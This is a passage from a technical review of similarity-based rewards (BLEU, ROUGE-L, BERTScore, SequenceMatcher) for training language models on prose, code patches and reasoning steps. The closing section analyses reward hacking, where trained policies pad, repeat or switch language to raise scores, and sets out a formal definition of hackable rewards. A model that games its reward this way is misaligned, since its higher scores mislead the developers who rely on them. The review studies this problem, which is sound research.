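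Li and colleagues compared ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a 3-billion-parameter reward model with their own scorer, PrefBERT. PrefBERT is a 150-million-parameter encoder that takes the reference and the output together and predicts a quality rating. It was trained on 19,000 outputs rated from 1 to 5, with the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. It is a cross between a similarity scorer and a reward model, because it still needs a reference but has learned from examples which differences from the reference matter.

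GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers to the whole test set. Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 of the prompts without seeing the models' names. The results for the 3B model were as follows.

| Training | GPT-4 rating (1–5) | Human rating (1–5) | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
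| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRPO, reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore slightly lowered the model's ratings from GPT-4 and very slightly raised its ratings from humans. Only GPT-4 rated the 1.5B model, and those ratings fell much further, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore. By contrast, Chang and colleagues got a ten-point gain from BLEU on their largest Qwen model.

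One reason is probably that these models had no gross failures left to correct. Another is that many of the references were worse than what the models could already write. Li and colleagues describe the Reddit answers as casual and in many cases possibly wrong or of low quality. The 3B model's rating on those questions fell from 3.90 before training to 2.19 after SFT. A similarity reward also trains the model to resemble these references, but the average ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 over the whole run, which may be why the 3B model wasn't harmed more.

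PrefBERT used the same references and improved both models. It was trained on rated examples, so it could presumably give a high score to a good answer that didn't look much like the reference. However, the human ratings for PrefBERT contain an error. The paper gives an overall average of 3.36, which is lower than the average for each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). If the dataset averages are correct, PrefBERT's lead over the untrained model is about twice as large as the table shows.

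In the last row, GPT-4 liked the 710-word answers but the human raters found them far too wordy, which is a reason for caution about language-model judges. The main results of Chang and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues also depend on such a judge. In the comparison of BLEU with a reward model on the larger Qwen model, any bias towards length would have favoured BLEU, whose answers averaged 686 tokens against 554 for the reward model.

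### Rewarding selected words

The method from Jiang and colleagues that checks specific points, mentioned earlier, is called RLVRR. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists the key points that an answer should address and then picks keywords for each point from the reference. The keywords make up about 15 percent of the reference. During training, a program lists the keywords for each point in the order in which they occur in the reference, does the same for the output, and finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the two lists:

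content score = length of LCS / length of the longer list

Suppose the reference mentions "chlorophyll", "sunlight" and "glucose" in that order. An output that mentions only the first and last scores 2/3. An output that repeats the full sequence three times scores 1/3, because its list has nine words but the longest common subsequence (LCS) is still 3. Dividing by the length of the longer list stops the policy from raising its score through repetition. The scorer averages the scores for all the key points, using whichever of three references fits each point best.

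The style score comes from short programs that GPT-4o-mini writes for each reference. They check features such as length, headings and bullet points, and each has its own weight. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts with references by GPT-4o-mini and allowed outputs of up to 1,024 tokens. They also ran BLEU, a reward model and SFT on the same prompts, plus SFT on a set of 100,000. The figures are averages over five instruction-following benchmarks and three runs. (They aren't comparable with the averages from Chang and colleagues, because the benchmarks and scales differ.)

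| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

BLEU again produced large gains for the two base models, but it finished about 5 points behind the reward model on each, a much wider gap than Chang and colleagues had found. The random choice of prompts may explain part of the gap, since BLEU had done best on hard prompts in the earlier experiments. Jiang and colleagues also had little reason to tune BLEU carefully. The Llama model, the only one in the table that could already follow instructions, got worse with BLEU. This fits the results of Li and colleagues and the idea that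 BLEU mostly teaches a model to attempt the task.

RLVRR did best on all three models. To find out why, Jiang and colleagues removed parts of it and retrained the 3B model, which scores 31.1 with the full method. The score fell to 28.3 without the style checks and to 18.1 without the content score. Replacing the LCS formula with the share of keywords present lowered the score to 17.8, because the model padded its answers to fit more keywords. Using one reference instead of three lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

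Choosing the keywords at random, but leaving out common words such as "the", gave 27.0, which is still better than BLEU and about level with SFT. So the language model's choice of keywords adds about 4 points, and the rest of RLVRR's advantage over BLEU must come from other factors, such as the style checks and the exclusion of common words. Testing BLEU with the same style checks would separate these effects.

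### Two references for dangerous requests

Zhao and colleagues applied their BERTScore reward to requests such as how to find and publish someone's personal information. A good answer to these should be both helpful and harmless, so their method, RefAlign, uses two references per prompt, the more helpful answer and the safer one. It computes an advantage for each and adds them up:

advantage = helpfulness advantage + 4 × harmlessness advantage

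When the same answer is both the most helpful and the safest, the second term drops out. RefAlign calculates each advantage as the reward minus the mean for the prompt, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and limits it to between −0.1 and 0.1. Training used only two outputs per prompt, each up to 384 tokens long, and no KL penalty.

The trained model started from Alpaca-7B. Its opponent was Beaver-v3.0, which had gone through three rounds of training with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate model that scores harm. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 83 inappropriate questions. The remaining percentages in the table below are ties.

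| Model | More harmless than Beaver | Less harmless | More helpful | Less helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no further training | 17% | 64% | 13% | 76% |
| RefAlign, references from an existing dataset | 14% | 75% | 39% | 45% |
| RefAlign, references by Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 29% | 49% | 35% |

With good references, BERTScore did better than a pipeline that needed two trained scoring models and a large set of human preferences. With references from the existing dataset, some of which Zhao and colleagues describe as low-quality or mislabelled, the same scorer made the model more helpful but no safer. METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also recognises related words, did much worse than BERTScore with the better references, winning 29 percent of the comparisons for harmlessness.

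Eighty-three questions is a small test. On about 3,000 prompts, RefAlign scored slightly higher than Beaver on helpfulness and slightly lower on safety, which is still a good result given that the Beaver project's own models did the scoring. A more serious problem is that the successful version learned from reference answers written by a model ten times its size. The comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned directly on those answers, so the references, rather than the reward, may explain some or all of the success.

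Similarity can also be used less directly. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier study of summarisation in which METEOR failed as a direct reward. The researchers also used it to label which of two summaries was better, and trained a reward model on those labels. This puts a learned scorer between the metric and the policy, but similarity rewards are supposed to remove the need to train one.

### Fine-tuning on the references instead

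All these methods need references, which researchers could instead use for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The evidence on whether a similarity reward works better than SFT depends a lot on how the researchers ran it.

In their main comparison, Chang and colleagues ran SFT for one pass through the 5,000 references, or about 156 steps, and GRPO for 1,250 steps. In an appendix, they also ran SFT for 1,250 steps. It then beat training with BLEU as the reward by 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.9 on the 3B model, and matched it on Llama. They rightly say that no comparison between two such different procedures is completely fair, but SFT still uses less compute for the same number of steps because it doesn't have to generate outputs. Jiang and colleagues gave SFT three passes, and it beat training with BLEU by 2.9 to 4.7 points on all three models.

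Using BLEU instead of a reward model saves most of the scoring time but shortens training only slightly, because generating text takes up far more of each step than scoring it. In timings by Jiang and colleagues, a step took 132 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 122 with BLEU, a saving of 7 percent.

Some of the clearest figures come from experiments on Tibetan in which Zhang and colleagues used cosine similarity between embeddings as the reward. They briefly trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on 5,000 examples, then ran GRPO on the rest of the data, about 90,000 translation pairs or 15,000 headlines. For comparison, they trained another copy with SFT on all the data.

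| Task and training | Word overlap with reference | Embedding similarity | Judge's preference | Chinese reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, SFT | 0.60 | 0.83 | 59% | 41.8 |
| Translation, GRPO | 0.45 | 0.72 | 34% | 47.0 |
| Headlines, SFT | 0.31 | 0.65 | 35% | 44.2 |
| Headlines, GRPO | 0.25 | 0.64 | 51% | 45.1 |

(Word overlap is BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L for headlines. GPT-5.2 was the judge, and the remaining comparisons were ties.)

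In translation, SFT got closer to the references than GRPO did, even on the measure GRPO was trained to raise. Imitating the references directly seems more efficient if the aim is to resemble them. The judge also preferred the SFT model for translation, where the range of good answers is fairly narrow. For headlines, where the range is wider, it preferred the GRPO model even though that model's headlines shared fewer words with the references, as one would hope from a reward that accepts other wordings. However, headlines are far too short to count as long-form text, and no human readers took part.

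The last column supports the other argument for reinforcement learning, that it does less damage to the model's existing knowledge. After the translation training, the GRPO model was 5 points better at answering questions about Chinese texts. Jiang and colleagues saw something similar with Qwen2.5-3B. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.8 to 60.4 after SFT on 100,000 examples, but was 67.2 after GRPO with BLEU. It fell only to 66.1 after SFT on 10,000 examples, so the damage came mainly from the larger run.

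This advantage may have little to do with similarity itself. Zhang and colleagues trained with SFT for three passes and with GRPO for one, and the SFT learning rate was 40 times the GRPO rate. Learning rates aren't exactly comparable between the two methods, but a model whose weights change less will generally forget less. A fairer test would compare the two models once they were equally good at Tibetan. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the translation models could learn to write headlines from 1,000 examples. The GRPO model's headlines were only slightly closer to the references by embedding similarity (0.57 against 0.55), and the two models scored nearly the same on ROUGE-L.

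SFT models can also memorise their references. Jiang and colleagues compared their SFT and RLVRR models on 1,000 prompts from the training data and 1,000 new ones. The SFT model's answers were slightly closer to the references than the RLVRR model's on the training prompts (embedding similarity of 0.85 against 0.84), but less close on the new ones (0.76 against 0.78). They also trained the base model with SFT on the RLVRR model's answers. This scored 29.2, compared with 26.7 for SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same prompts. A model may learn more easily from good answers in its own style than from a stronger model's answers.

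The case against SFT is much stronger when the references are poor. SFT drastically lowered the ratings of both of Li and colleagues' models, while PrefBERT raised them. Li and colleagues blame the references and say that SFT remains valuable when good human-written data is available. ROUGE-L and BERTScore harmed the 3B model less than SFT did, but with references that bad, not training at all would have worked about as well.

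The comparisons favour SFT over plain similarity rewards when the references are good and training runs long enough. The methods that beat SFT most convincingly, PrefBERT and RLVRR, both depend on extra information about what matters in an answer. PrefBERT gets this from human or model ratings, and RLVRR gets it from a language model's analysis of each reference. Neither study tested SFT with the same extra information, for instance by using PrefBERT to filter out bad references first.

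### How long the outputs were

All five studies set a limit on how much the policy could write during training.

| Study | Main similarity-based rewards | Longest output in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Embedding similarity | 256 tokens |
| Zhao and colleagues | BERTScore, METEOR | 384 tokens |
| Chang and colleagues | BLEU, BERTScore | 512 tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | BLEU, RLVRR | 1,024 tokens |
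| Li and colleagues | ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT | 1,024 tokens |

The highest limit corresponds to about 800 words, but typical outputs were much shorter. Li and colleagues' models averaged 180 to 258 words with the three rewards in the table. The best RefAlign model averaged 884 characters, or perhaps 150 words.

When tested, Chang and colleagues' models wrote answers longer than the limit used in training. Answers from the 7B model trained with BLEU averaged 686 tokens over the four benchmarks and 746 on the one with the hardest prompts, where it scored slightly higher than the model trained with the reward model. Its training on shorter answers evidently carried over to somewhat longer ones.

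Reports or stories of several thousand words would be a big step from there. A single score would have to guide more than 6,000 tokens in a 5,000-word output. BLEU seems best at correcting failures such as ignoring the request or answering in the wrong language, which are rare in any model that can write 5,000 coherent words. Such outputs are more likely to differ in their argument, accuracy or structure over many pages, and none of these training runs tested whether a similarity reward can improve those.

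## What training on similarity rewards has done for code patches and reasoning steps

Code patches and step-by-step solutions suit similarity scorers better than essays do. They have a fixed format or a natural order that an alignment can use, and usually fewer acceptable versions. They can also be checked without comparison to a reference text, because a patch can be run against the program's tests and a mathematics problem has a known answer. Researchers can therefore train a model on similarity and then measure whether it has improved at the task without using a language model as a judge.

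### Rewarding resemblance to the developers' patch

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to fix bugs in real software. Their training data came from the public history of projects on GitHub. Each example contains a bug report, the full contents of the relevant files, and the patch (a list of edits) that the developers accepted. The files include some that the developers did not change, because in early experiments the model had learned to edit every file it was shown.

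The model reasons about the bug and then writes its edits in a prescribed format. The reward is −1 if the format is wrong. Otherwise it is the SequenceMatcher ratio (0 to 1) between the model's patch and the developers' patch. No code runs during training.

At first, the model mostly learns the format from this reward. Before training, Llama produced correctly formatted edits for only 12.2 percent of test problems. Wei and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per problem, so a typical early group might have had two valid patches, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.7, and 14 outputs at −1. GRPO would give the two patches advantages of +2.45 and +2.83, and each of the other outputs −0.38. The difference between the two patches has little effect on training until most outputs have the right format.

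To measure repair skill alone, Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that needed changing and let it write one patch per problem. The SFT model in the table below learned from synthetic examples, which Llama itself wrote from the same GitHub data, and from general coding and chat data.

| Model | Correct format | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| SFT | 96.2% | 29.6% |
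| GRPO with similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Most of the jump from 5.4 to 34.8 percent could come from learning the format. When the format was right, the untrained model fixed the bug 44 percent of the time and the GRPO model 36 percent. This doesn't mean that training made the model worse at repair, since the untrained model may have managed the format mainly on easy problems. The comparison with SFT is more informative because both models had mastered the format. The GRPO model fixed 26 more of the 500 bugs than the SFT model. But the SFT model didn't train on the developers' patches directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

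The similarity-trained model also did better on tasks it hadn't trained for. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its score rose from 63.2 to 73.7 under strict rules about answer format. When the graders accepted a second way of marking the answer, the model without this training already scored 70.9, so about three quarters of that gain also came from format. On a test of predicting which input would make a program produce a given output, the score rose from 60.5 to 71.6.

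The paper's best-known result, from February 2025, is that the model solved 41.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. This was the best published score for a model with under 100 billion parameters. Training involved no tests, but this score depended on them. The model wrote 500 patches for each problem, along with tests, and a separate step ran the tests to choose one patch. With 20 patches per problem, the score was 33.6 percent.

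The score is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI, which had published the benchmark, dropped it in February 2026. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that most of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. The other software results in this section use the same benchmark, so they are still useful for comparing models trained from the same starting point, but less useful for measuring how well a model programs.

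### Graded similarity or exact match

Wei and colleagues also trained a version of the model with an all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if the patch matched the developers' patch exactly and 0 if it didn't. Both versions learned the format about equally well, but the one with the graded reward became better at fixing bugs. The average all-or-nothing reward was still about zero at the end of training.

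GRPO explains this result well, because it learns from differences in reward within a group of outputs. Developers can fix most bugs in many ways, so almost no patch matches the reference exactly. Once the model has learned the format, an exact-match reward gives nearly every output 0, and most groups provide no training signal. A graded reward still ranks the outputs. The result therefore shows only that some signal is better than almost none, not that similarity is a good signal.

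*STAR* (2026) makes a similar comparison for function calls, the short, fixed-format commands that a model writes to use another program. A call with the right function and the right main argument, but an error elsewhere, gets 0 from an exact-match reward and 0.5 from the paper's similarity reward. A call with errors only in capitalization gets 0 from the exact-match reward and 1.0 from the similarity reward. The fixed format makes this possible because the scorer can compare function names with function names and arguments with arguments. In another example, the model looks up an airport that it already looked up earlier in the conversation. A reward based only on whether the call fits the user's latest question gives it full marks, whereas comparison with the reference response gives it 0. These examples were chosen to illustrate the method, so they don't indicate how often such cases occur.

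Partial credit can come from measures other than similarity. *BoostAPR* (2026), also on program repair, trains its reward models on a score that combines whether a patch can be applied, the share of tests it passes, and a penalty for large edits. A patch that passes eight out of ten tests gets more credit than one that passes two, even if it looks less like the developers' patch.

### Correct patches that look different

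Suppose a Python program should do something only if a list called "items" isn't empty, and the developers' fix was the first line in this table.

| Line | Correct? | SequenceMatcher ratio |
|---|---|---|
| `if len(items) > 0:` | yes (reference) | 1.00 |
| `if len(items) > 1:` | no, it ignores lists with one item | 0.94 |
| `if items:` | yes | 0.67 |

The ratios compare the lines character by character. The wrong line differs from the reference in one character, while the correct alternative lacks half of the reference's characters. This is the same failure as with the enlarged heart, and the fixed format of a patch doesn't prevent it. Patches usually quote some unchanged lines around each edit, which would raise both scores and narrow the gap between them. But GRPO can magnify the remaining gap.

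Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring other solutions that work equally well. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, make the same criticism and add that penalising valid solutions introduces noise and wastes training samples. Neither group measured how often this happens.

One way to reduce the problem is to keep the developers' patch as the reference but replace the text comparison with a language model's judgment. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, compares the two approaches. In the judged version, Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model, is asked whether the two patches are similar in meaning, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". The researchers also tried setting rewards below 0.5 to zero. They tested each model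 both with the files that needed changing and with the four files that an automatic search ranked highest.

| Reward used in training | Bugs fixed, right files given | Bugs fixed, files from search |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, 0 if below 0.5 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Judged similarity | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Judged similarity, 0 if below 0.5 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

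Every reward helped, and judged similarity helped slightly more than text similarity. The paper concludes that text similarity below 0.5 is an unreliable guide, because ignoring it improved the results. But the improvements were 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, or one and two problems out of 500. These differences are too small to support that conclusion, even as averages over four runs. The evidence that judged similarity works better than text similarity isn't much stronger, since its advantage without the cut-off was between two and six problems.

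The final Nemotron-Cascade models could already repair code when they began their last stage of training, which rewarded similarity to a reference as scored by a judge model. The share of bugs they fixed rose by 3.5 percentage points for the largest model and by more than 5 for the two smaller ones. In prose, models that already followed instructions mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained on plain similarity rewards. But the Nemotron-Cascade judge was far larger than the models it trained, so these gains are better evidence for using a strong model with a reference than for similarity itself.

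### Running the tests instead

An alternative to rewarding similarity is to run the patch and see whether it works. Test results don't depend on how a patch is worded, so in principle tests accept every correct solution. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on execution wherever running the code takes few resources. If test results are available but sparse, it suggests keeping them as the main reward and adding similarity for guidance in between. If no tests can run, developers can use similarity, but they shouldn't treat it as evidence that the code is correct.

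Tests have practical problems of their own, which are the reason for trying similarity in the first place. Each problem needs a working copy of the software in an isolated environment. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that building one takes about seven minutes of human work, even with a language model's help. They say that existing datasets contain fewer than 5,000 real problems that can be run in this way, and that running hundreds of environments at once during training often causes crashes. Many projects don't have suitable tests at all. Among about 365,000 suitable code changes from popular Python projects, only 28 percent came with tests. (One passage in the paper says that 28 percent had none, but the counts in its appendix show the opposite.)

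Tests can also misjudge patches. If they don't cover every case, a patch can pass without fixing the bug, and OpenAI's audit found many tests that fail correct patches. A similarity reward routinely penalizes correct patches because it marks down every solution that differs from the reference, while a test fails a correct patch only if it checks a detail that a correct solution doesn't need.

Xu and colleagues propose R4P, a 32-billion-parameter language model that verifies patches without tests or a reference patch. It reads a bug report and four proposed patches, reasons about them, and lists the ones it considers correct. They trained it with GRPO on patches that tests had already labelled as right or wrong, and its reward was the share of the four verdicts it got right.

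Showing the model several patches at once turned out to be important, because models that see a single patch tend to overrate it. When they see four, they can notice, for example, that one patch handles a missing value and another doesn't.

R4P correctly judged 72.2 percent of the patches in a test set where roughly half were correct. OpenAI's o3 scored 71.5 percent and Gemini-2.5-Pro 72.7 percent, but R4P got all four verdicts right more often than either. R4P was useful as a reward despite its errors. When Xu and colleagues trained a bug-fixing system based on Qwen3-32B with R4P as the only source of reward, the share of problems it solved rose by 10 percentage points to 26.2 percent. Letting R4P choose among 16 patches per problem raised that to 32.8 percent.

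R4P takes less than a second per patch, while running the tests takes an average of 50 seconds for the developers' own patches. Patches written by a model can take much longer to test because they may contain endless loops. During the training of Xu and colleagues' system, 29 of 49 validation problems reached the 30-minute time limit.

These results don't establish that R4P is a better reward than similarity, because Xu and colleagues didn't train the same system on both. The 26.2 percent isn't comparable with SWE-RL's 41.0 percent either, because SWE-RL used a larger model with 500 attempts at each problem. R4P can accept a patch unlike the one the developers wrote, which avoids the main weakness of similarity. But it has weaknesses that similarity lacks. It is less accurate on short patches, and Xu and colleagues recommend giving no reward to extremely short ones. They also warn that its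 judgments may become less accurate as the system it trains improves, because R4P's parameters stay fixed.

Learned scores and tests may work best together. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that judges attempts at software problems without running any code. Using it in reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved by 3 percentage points over training that relied on execution.

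### Copying an expert one step at a time

All the rewards so far score a finished output, but *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) scores each step of a solution separately. Its aim is to train small models on mathematics problems so hard that every sampled answer is wrong. A reward for the right final answer is useless on such problems, because every answer in a group gets the same reward and the group provides no training signal.

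Their training set has 1,000 hard questions with step-by-step numbered solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They held back 60 questions for choosing the best version of each trained model. A solution with ten steps becomes nine training examples. In the fifth, the model receives the question and the first four steps of the expert solution, generates its own reasoning, and then writes the fifth step. The reward is the SequenceMatcher ratio between its step and the expert's step, or −1 if the format is wrong.

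The model's thinking doesn't count towards the reward, so the model can reason in any way that leads to something close to the expert's next step. This removes much of the pressure to copy wording, which is a problem with SFT on complete solutions.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each figure is the average of seven scores on four sets of competition-level problems, because Deng and colleagues scored three of the sets in two ways.

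| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on the expert's reasoning | 16.6 |
| SFT on the expert's numbered solutions | 16.3 |
| GRPO, right final answer | 24.5 |
| GRPO, similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 |
| GRPO, similarity of each step | 27.6 |
| The same, followed by GRPO with right final answer | 28.3 |

Deng and colleagues report an average of 27.6 for step-by-step similarity, but the seven scores they list for it average 26.9, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. The other averages in the table are correct. With the lower figure, step-by-step similarity beats whole-solution similarity by 1.0 points instead of 1.7.

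These differences are small. Three of the seven scores come from a single attempt at 30 or 40 problems, so one more correct solution would add about 0.4 points to the average. The three scores that average 32 attempts per problem are more reliable. On those alone, the untrained model averages 22.4, training on either final answers or whole-solution similarity gives 23.5, and training on step-by-step similarity gives 23.9. Combining step similarity with final answers gives the most convincing result, 24.7. Imitating the expert probably helps the model get some answers right, which the final-answer reward can then reinforce.

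The gap between similarity rewards and SFT is much clearer here. For prose, SFT generally matched or beat plain similarity rewards when the references were good. Here, SFT on the same solutions lowered the score by 8 points, so letting the model write its own attempts made a real difference. A thousand long, difficult solutions are probably too few for a small model to learn from by imitation, and it may pick up only their surface features.

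Deng and colleagues also found that training worked only when they left out groups with nearly equal rewards. Without this filter, the model trained on step-by-step similarity scored 24.7, practically the same as with no training. This fits GRPO's tendency to magnify tiny differences in reward. None of the prose experiments above reported such a filter for their similarity rewards, so some might have done better with one.

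A short step is no easier to judge than a long text if the scorer doesn't understand what it says. One of the solutions printed in the paper contains the line "x > 1". The false line "x < 1" has a ratio of 0.8 to it, while "1 < x", which is equivalent, has a ratio of 0.2. Steps in the training data are usually longer and include some explanation in words, so a wrong symbol lowers the score even less. The method is protected because the model has seen the correct solution up to that point, which often makes the next step fairly predictable. This is also a limitation, because in use the model has to continue from its own earlier steps, some of which may be wrong.

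The same method works for software, where a step is a command the model issues, such as a file search. Deng and colleagues split 5,000 successful repair sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on them. Given the right files, the model fixed 14.8 percent of the bugs, up from 5.8 percent before training. SWE-Gym-7B, an SFT model trained from the same starting model, fixed 8.4 percent. Better demonstrations could explain some of the difference, because SWE-Gym-7B learned from different sessions, produced by older models, though Deng and colleagues call the comparison direct and fair.

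### Aligning chains of reasoning about medical images

The experiment by Gulluk and Gevaert comes closer to prose, because their reasoning steps are ordinary sentences. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images, to answer questions about X-rays, CT scans and tissue samples. The model first went through SFT on the reference chains of reasoning. GRPO then used the sum of three rewards:

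- 1 point if the output had the required format
- 1 point if the final answer matched the known answer exactly
- exp(−d), where d is the DTW distance between the two chains of sentence embeddings, divided by the number of steps in the reference

The last reward is 1 for a perfect copy and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. If every pair of sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the path had as many pairs as the reference has steps, d would be 0.45 and the reward 0.64. At a similarity of 0.7, d would be 0.77 and the reward 0.46. (This assumes embeddings of length 1, for which the distance is the square root of 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.)

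A right answer earns a full point, which usually outweighs any difference in alignment reward between two chains. But when all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, they get the same exact-match reward, so only the alignment reward ranks the chains and gives the model something to learn from. Such groups must be common here, because many of the questions have only two possible answers.

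Gulluk and Gevaert also tried Needleman-Wunsch in place of DTW. The score for pairing two sentences is their cosine similarity, minus a penalty if the similarity is below a threshold. The first unpaired sentence in a run incurs a penalty, and each one after it usually incurs a smaller one. When the later penalties are smaller, one missing passage lowers the score less than the same number of sentences missing throughout the chain. With penalties of 0.5 and 0.1, for example, skipping three sentences in a row would subtract 0.7, and skipping three separate sentences would subtract 1.5.

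The results below are averages over six sets of medical questions.

| Training | Accuracy | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.598 | 0.845 |
| GRPO, format | 0.594 | 0.842 |
| GRPO, format and exact match | 0.659 | 0.870 |
| The same plus Needleman-Wunsch | 0.672 | 0.876 |
| The same plus DTW | 0.689 | 0.881 |
| The same plus both | 0.676 | 0.876 |

DTW raised accuracy by 3 percentage points over the exact-match reward, and Needleman-Wunsch raised it by 1.3. Using both was worse than using DTW alone. DTW may have done better because it tolerates steps split over two sentences, or because of the Needleman-Wunsch score's scale. The appendix defines that score as a total over all the steps and doesn't mention rescaling it. Without rescaling, a perfect ten-step chain would earn 10 points and a right answer 1, so the answer would contribute little to the reward.

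Accuracy is the only measure here that doesn't depend on similarity. The paper also reports BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BERTScore and COMET, which compare the final answer with the known answer. Nearly all of them rise along with accuracy, but this adds little information, because many of the answers are just a word or two, and when such an answer becomes correct, it also becomes more similar to the known answer.

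The accuracy figures also call for caution. A reward for correct format alone, which contains no information about the answers, raised accuracy by 13 percentage points over SFT on Path-VQA and lowered it by 10 on OmniMed-VQA. If a reward that ignores content can change accuracy this much, a gain of 3 points isn't conclusive. DTW did, however, improve on exact match in all six datasets, with gains ranging from 1.1 points on RAD-VQA to 4.6 on Path-VQA and SLAKE-VQA.

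Gulluk and Gevaert never trained with an alignment reward alone, so the experiment shows only that alignment can add something to a reward that already checks the answer. They also did not measure whether the reasoning became more accurate, which is the most important question about a reward for reasoning. The reference chains are uncertain too. Two models that could see the images wrote them, but DeepSeek-R1, which approved each step, accepts only text and so could not see the images.

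Order does seem to matter, however. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), which also deals with medical questions, tested a reward that ignores it. The reward was the number of distinct words the model's reasoning shared with a reference, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, with a penalty for repetition. The model learned something from this reward, but less than from one based on paths through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. As the paper points out, shared words can show that the reasoning mentions the right conditions and mechanisms, but not that it connects them correctly.

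### What order and format contribute

Some of the success with patches and reasoning steps comes from properties that a program can check without a similarity score, such as correct format. In SWE-RL, most of the measured improvement could have come from the model learning the format rule, which specifies exactly what a valid output looks like. Essays and reports have no format rule that would produce as much improvement.

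Structure also makes the comparison fairer. A patch concerns a particular bug in particular files, so two good patches are likely to overlap more than two good essays on the same question. When a solution is split into steps, the model starts each step from the same point as the expert, and a mistake in one step affects only that step's reward. The references are also better, because project developers had accepted every patch in SWE-RL's training data, and the repair sessions that Deng and colleagues used had all produced patches verified as correct.

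These comparisons do not establish whether a patch works or a step is true. An alignment can show that the model wrote something similar to the expert's text in the same place, but text with a reversed inequality or an off-by-one error still matches almost perfectly. The experiments used tests and known answers to check whether the similarity reward had helped, and the medical experiment also used the known answers as part of the reward.

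Applying the step-by-step method to a long report would mean showing the model the first four paragraphs of an expert's report and rewarding it for writing something like the fifth. The earlier steps of a proof often leave only a few sensible ways to continue, but the expert's fifth paragraph might discuss costs where the model could reasonably discuss risks, give a counterexample, or summarize the evidence so far. Deng and colleagues expect their method to be less effective on tasks that don't divide cleanly into steps, and leave those tasks to future research.

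## How optimisation exploits similarity scorers

The fourth premise is that a scorer's ranking still holds for the outputs that training produces. This failed in several training runs, where rewards rose while the policies began to produce padding, repetition or, in one experiment, text in the wrong language. Researchers have countermeasures for most of these problems, but none is complete.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

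Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Let J₁(π) be the average score that a policy π gets from a similarity scorer, and J₂(π) the average quality of its outputs. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

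The radiology example meets this condition. If a policy replaces "heart size is normal" with "the heart is enlarged", its ROUGE-L score doubles even though the report is now false.

A scorer can be hackable even if it ranks every single output correctly. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 |

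A policy that always gives the fair answer averages 0.6 in quality and 0.3 in score. A policy that gives the good answer half the time and the bad answer the other half averages 0.5 in both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the score but lowers the quality, because the score undervalues the fair answer. Only a score that is a straight-line function of quality would rule this out.

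Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. They prove that, when every possible policy is allowed, this holds only if both functions rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. No similarity scorer ranks all policies as a careful reader would, so a higher score from one does not guarantee better writing.

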